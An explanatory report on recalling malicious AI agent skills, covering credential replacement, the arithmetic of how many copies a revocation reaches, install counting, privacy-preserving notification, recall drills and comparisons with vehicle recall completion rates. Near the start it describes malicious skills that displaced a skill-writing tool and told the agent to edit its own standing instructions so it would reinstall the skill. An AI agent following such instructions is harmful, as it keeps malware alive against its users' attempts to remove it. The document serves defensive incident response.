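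The notice should give the exact repository, the dates, the digests and the steps readers should take. Zenity Labs also listed the genuine Paperclip and Browser Use projects, because the attacker had imitated both and defenders might otherwise have blocked the real ones.

Zenity Labs recommends treating a machine as compromised if the program ran on it. If the owner can't rule that out, they should replace every credential the agent could reach. They should cancel the old credentials immediately from a different machine, but keep the new ones off the affected machine until the seventh step is complete, because anything the skill left behind could steal them too.

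Undoing a skill's changes can mean restoring what it removed as well as deleting what it added. Zenity (2026) described one malicious skill that uninstalled Claude's skill-creator, a tool for writing skills, and took its place. Another told the agent to edit its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill after a deletion. The final check should therefore include a new session and a second look a day or so later.

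### How many copies a recall reaches

Suppose there are 100,000 copies of a recalled skill. All the figures in this example are invented. Users installed 70% of the copies through a managed channel, such as a marketplace that passes revocations to the runtime. Of those, 90% are in runtimes that honour revocations, and 95% of those are on machines that connect within a week. The number disabled is:

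100,000 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 59,850

The recall misses the other 40,150. Of these, 30,000 came from outside the managed channel, 7,000 are in runtimes that ignore revocations, and 3,150 are on machines that have not connected.

| Factor | Current level | Extra copies disabled per percentage point | Extra copies disabled at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed channel | 70% | 855 | 25,650 |
| Runtime honours revocations | 90% | 665 | 6,650 |
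| Machine connects within a week | 95% | 630 | 3,150 |

The managed channel is the factor most worth improving because it has the lowest percentage. It has the most room to grow, and each point gained is multiplied by the two higher percentages. But persuading thousands of people to change how they install skills could be much harder than persuading one company to update its runtime. A runtime could make that change unnecessary by checking every skill it loads, wherever the skill came from. The recall would then disable 85,500 copies, if the unmanaged copies were otherwise like the rest.

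The multiplication is exact here because each percentage applies only to the copies left after the previous step. A real recall is more likely to produce three separate estimates, each covering all 100,000 copies. Multiplying those gives the right answer only if the three problems occur independently. The recall disables 70,000 copies if the problems overlap as much as possible, but only 55,000 if no copy has more than one.

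Some overlap is likely, since employers who use a managed channel probably also keep their runtimes up to date. With overlap, the recall reaches more than 59,850 copies, but fixing one factor adds fewer copies. In the extreme case, every copy with either of the other problems is also outside the managed channel, and improving the runtimes alone adds none.

The missed copies may also do more harm than the disabled ones. If people are twice as likely to use a missed copy, disabling 60% of the copies prevents only about 43% of the harm.

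### Counting copies before and after

The total number of copies is the hardest number to find. Install logs are the obvious source, but they have gaps. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the skills.sh installer automatically turns off its usage reports on continuous-integration machines, which build and test software. The July malware targeted those machines among others, so the install counts could have left out some of its victims.

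Saved install counts can help separate harmless installs from harmful ones. *Why this dashboard exists* describes a project that records the install counts on the skills.sh trending page every day. Subtracting the count on the day a skill became malicious from the final count gives the number of later installs. This number does not include people who installed the harmless version and then updated to the malicious one.

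ClawHub counts the logged-in users who have reported installing a skill, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*. Uninstalling a skill sends no report, so the count would stay the same even if a recall removed every copy. An earlier design, which OpenClaw still described in May 2026, recorded removals and stopped counting folders that had sent no report for 120 days. That design would have been more useful for measuring a recall, but it required ClawHub to store a list of each user's skill folders and their contents.

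Reports from runtimes are more direct, but they come only from runtimes that take part. In the invented example, 63,000 copies are in managed runtimes that honour revocations, and those runtimes would report success for 59,850 of them within a week. A registry that counted only these reports would calculate a 95% success rate, although the recall had reached just 60% of all copies.

An employer can get a better count by inventorying its own machines, using lockfiles such as the one in Mintlify's *Update system* and searching the disks for copies the lockfiles miss. The inventory should count refused copies separately from deleted ones, since a refused copy could still run in another runtime. The installer's update reports can't replace this inventory because they give the number of skills updated but not their names.

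### Notifying holders without tracking them

skills.sh keeps no list of people to notify. ClawHub removes a user's installs from its totals when the user deletes their account. It must therefore link installs to accounts, and could use those records to send recall notices.

Such records are valuable in an emergency, but they also reveal what people use their agents for, and a hacker or a court order could expose them. For most skills, it would be enough for the runtime to check the public revocation list and show a notice. People who also want an email could subscribe to recall notices for particular skills.

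The registry then has no direct way to learn how many copies remain. It could estimate the number with a survey method called randomised response. Each runtime tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether the recalled skill is still active. On tails, it reports "yes" or "no" at random. A single "yes" therefore reveals little about its user. If a share *y* of all reports is "yes", the skill is still active on a share of about 2*y* − 0.5 of runtimes. For example, if 27.5% of reports are "yes", the skill is still active on about 5% of runtimes.

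With a million runtimes, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 1,700 machines. That is precise enough for a skill on 50,000 machines but useless for one on 1,000. Each runtime should send only one report per recall, because repeated random answers would reveal the true one.

### Drills with a harmless skill

A drill avoids the counting problem because its organisers know how many copies they started with. They could put a harmless skill on 200 machines, using a registry for some and copying the folder by hand to others. They should pin some copies, build some into container images, and slightly edit others. They would then revoke the skill and record which machines still load it after an hour, a day and a week. If 60% of the machines no longer load it, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, provided the sample is random.

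*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by Air Security in June 2026 that resembled a drill for attackers. A recall drill should use an employer's machines or those of volunteers, and the test skill should only return a fixed phrase. Volunteers are probably more careful than most users, so their results may be too optimistic. A drill also can't measure how hard people would try to keep a skill they want.

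### Completion rates for vehicle recalls

Vehicle recalls are a useful comparison because manufacturers must report how many vehicles they have repaired. *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers recalls issued between 2010 and 2022.

| Vehicles | Time of measurement | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Major manufacturers' light vehicles | Fifth quarter of reporting | 61% |
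| Light vehicles with a repair available within 60 days | Fifth quarter | About 80% |
| Light vehicles with no repair available for a year | Fifth quarter | About 50% |
| Tesla's five largest recalls in the 2025 list | Eighth quarter | 96.5% to 99.7% |

The 61% is close to the result in the invented skill example only by coincidence, and the effect of delay is more informative. A skill recall will probably also work better if the first notice includes a replacement or clear instructions. More recent vehicle recalls may be moving faster. CarPro's *Recalls hit 28 million vehicles in 2025* cites an estimate that, by February 2026, manufacturers had repaired 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025.

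NHTSA also found higher completion rates for newer vehicles. One likely reason is that dealers still have the original buyer's contact details and service the car. They tend to lose contact with owners as cars are resold, much as a registry loses track of a skill when people copy it.

The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*. The company's seven smaller recalls had completion rates of about 69% to 89%. Software updates that owners receive automatically may explain some of the difference, but the list does not show which recalls used them, and NHTSA warns against comparing recalls.

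Such updates can be fast. According to TFLcar's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 219,000 Cars for Delayed Rearview Camera Images* (2026), Tesla's engineers learned of a camera fault on 10 April 2026 and began sending a fix the next day. The company notified NHTSA of the recall on 4 May. Tesla could act quickly because it controls the cars' software.

Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* also directs owners to a search tool where they can enter their vehicle identification number to see whether the recall covers their car. A skill registry could similarly let people search by a skill's digest if their runtime doesn't check the revocation list.

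NHTSA calculates the completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled, minus any that were exported, scrapped or stolen. A skill registry should keep the copies it can't reach in its total, even if it has to estimate their number, because they can still run, whereas a scrapped car is no longer a danger on the road. In the invented example, leaving out the 30,000 unmanaged copies would raise the rate from 60% to 85.5% without disabling any more copies.
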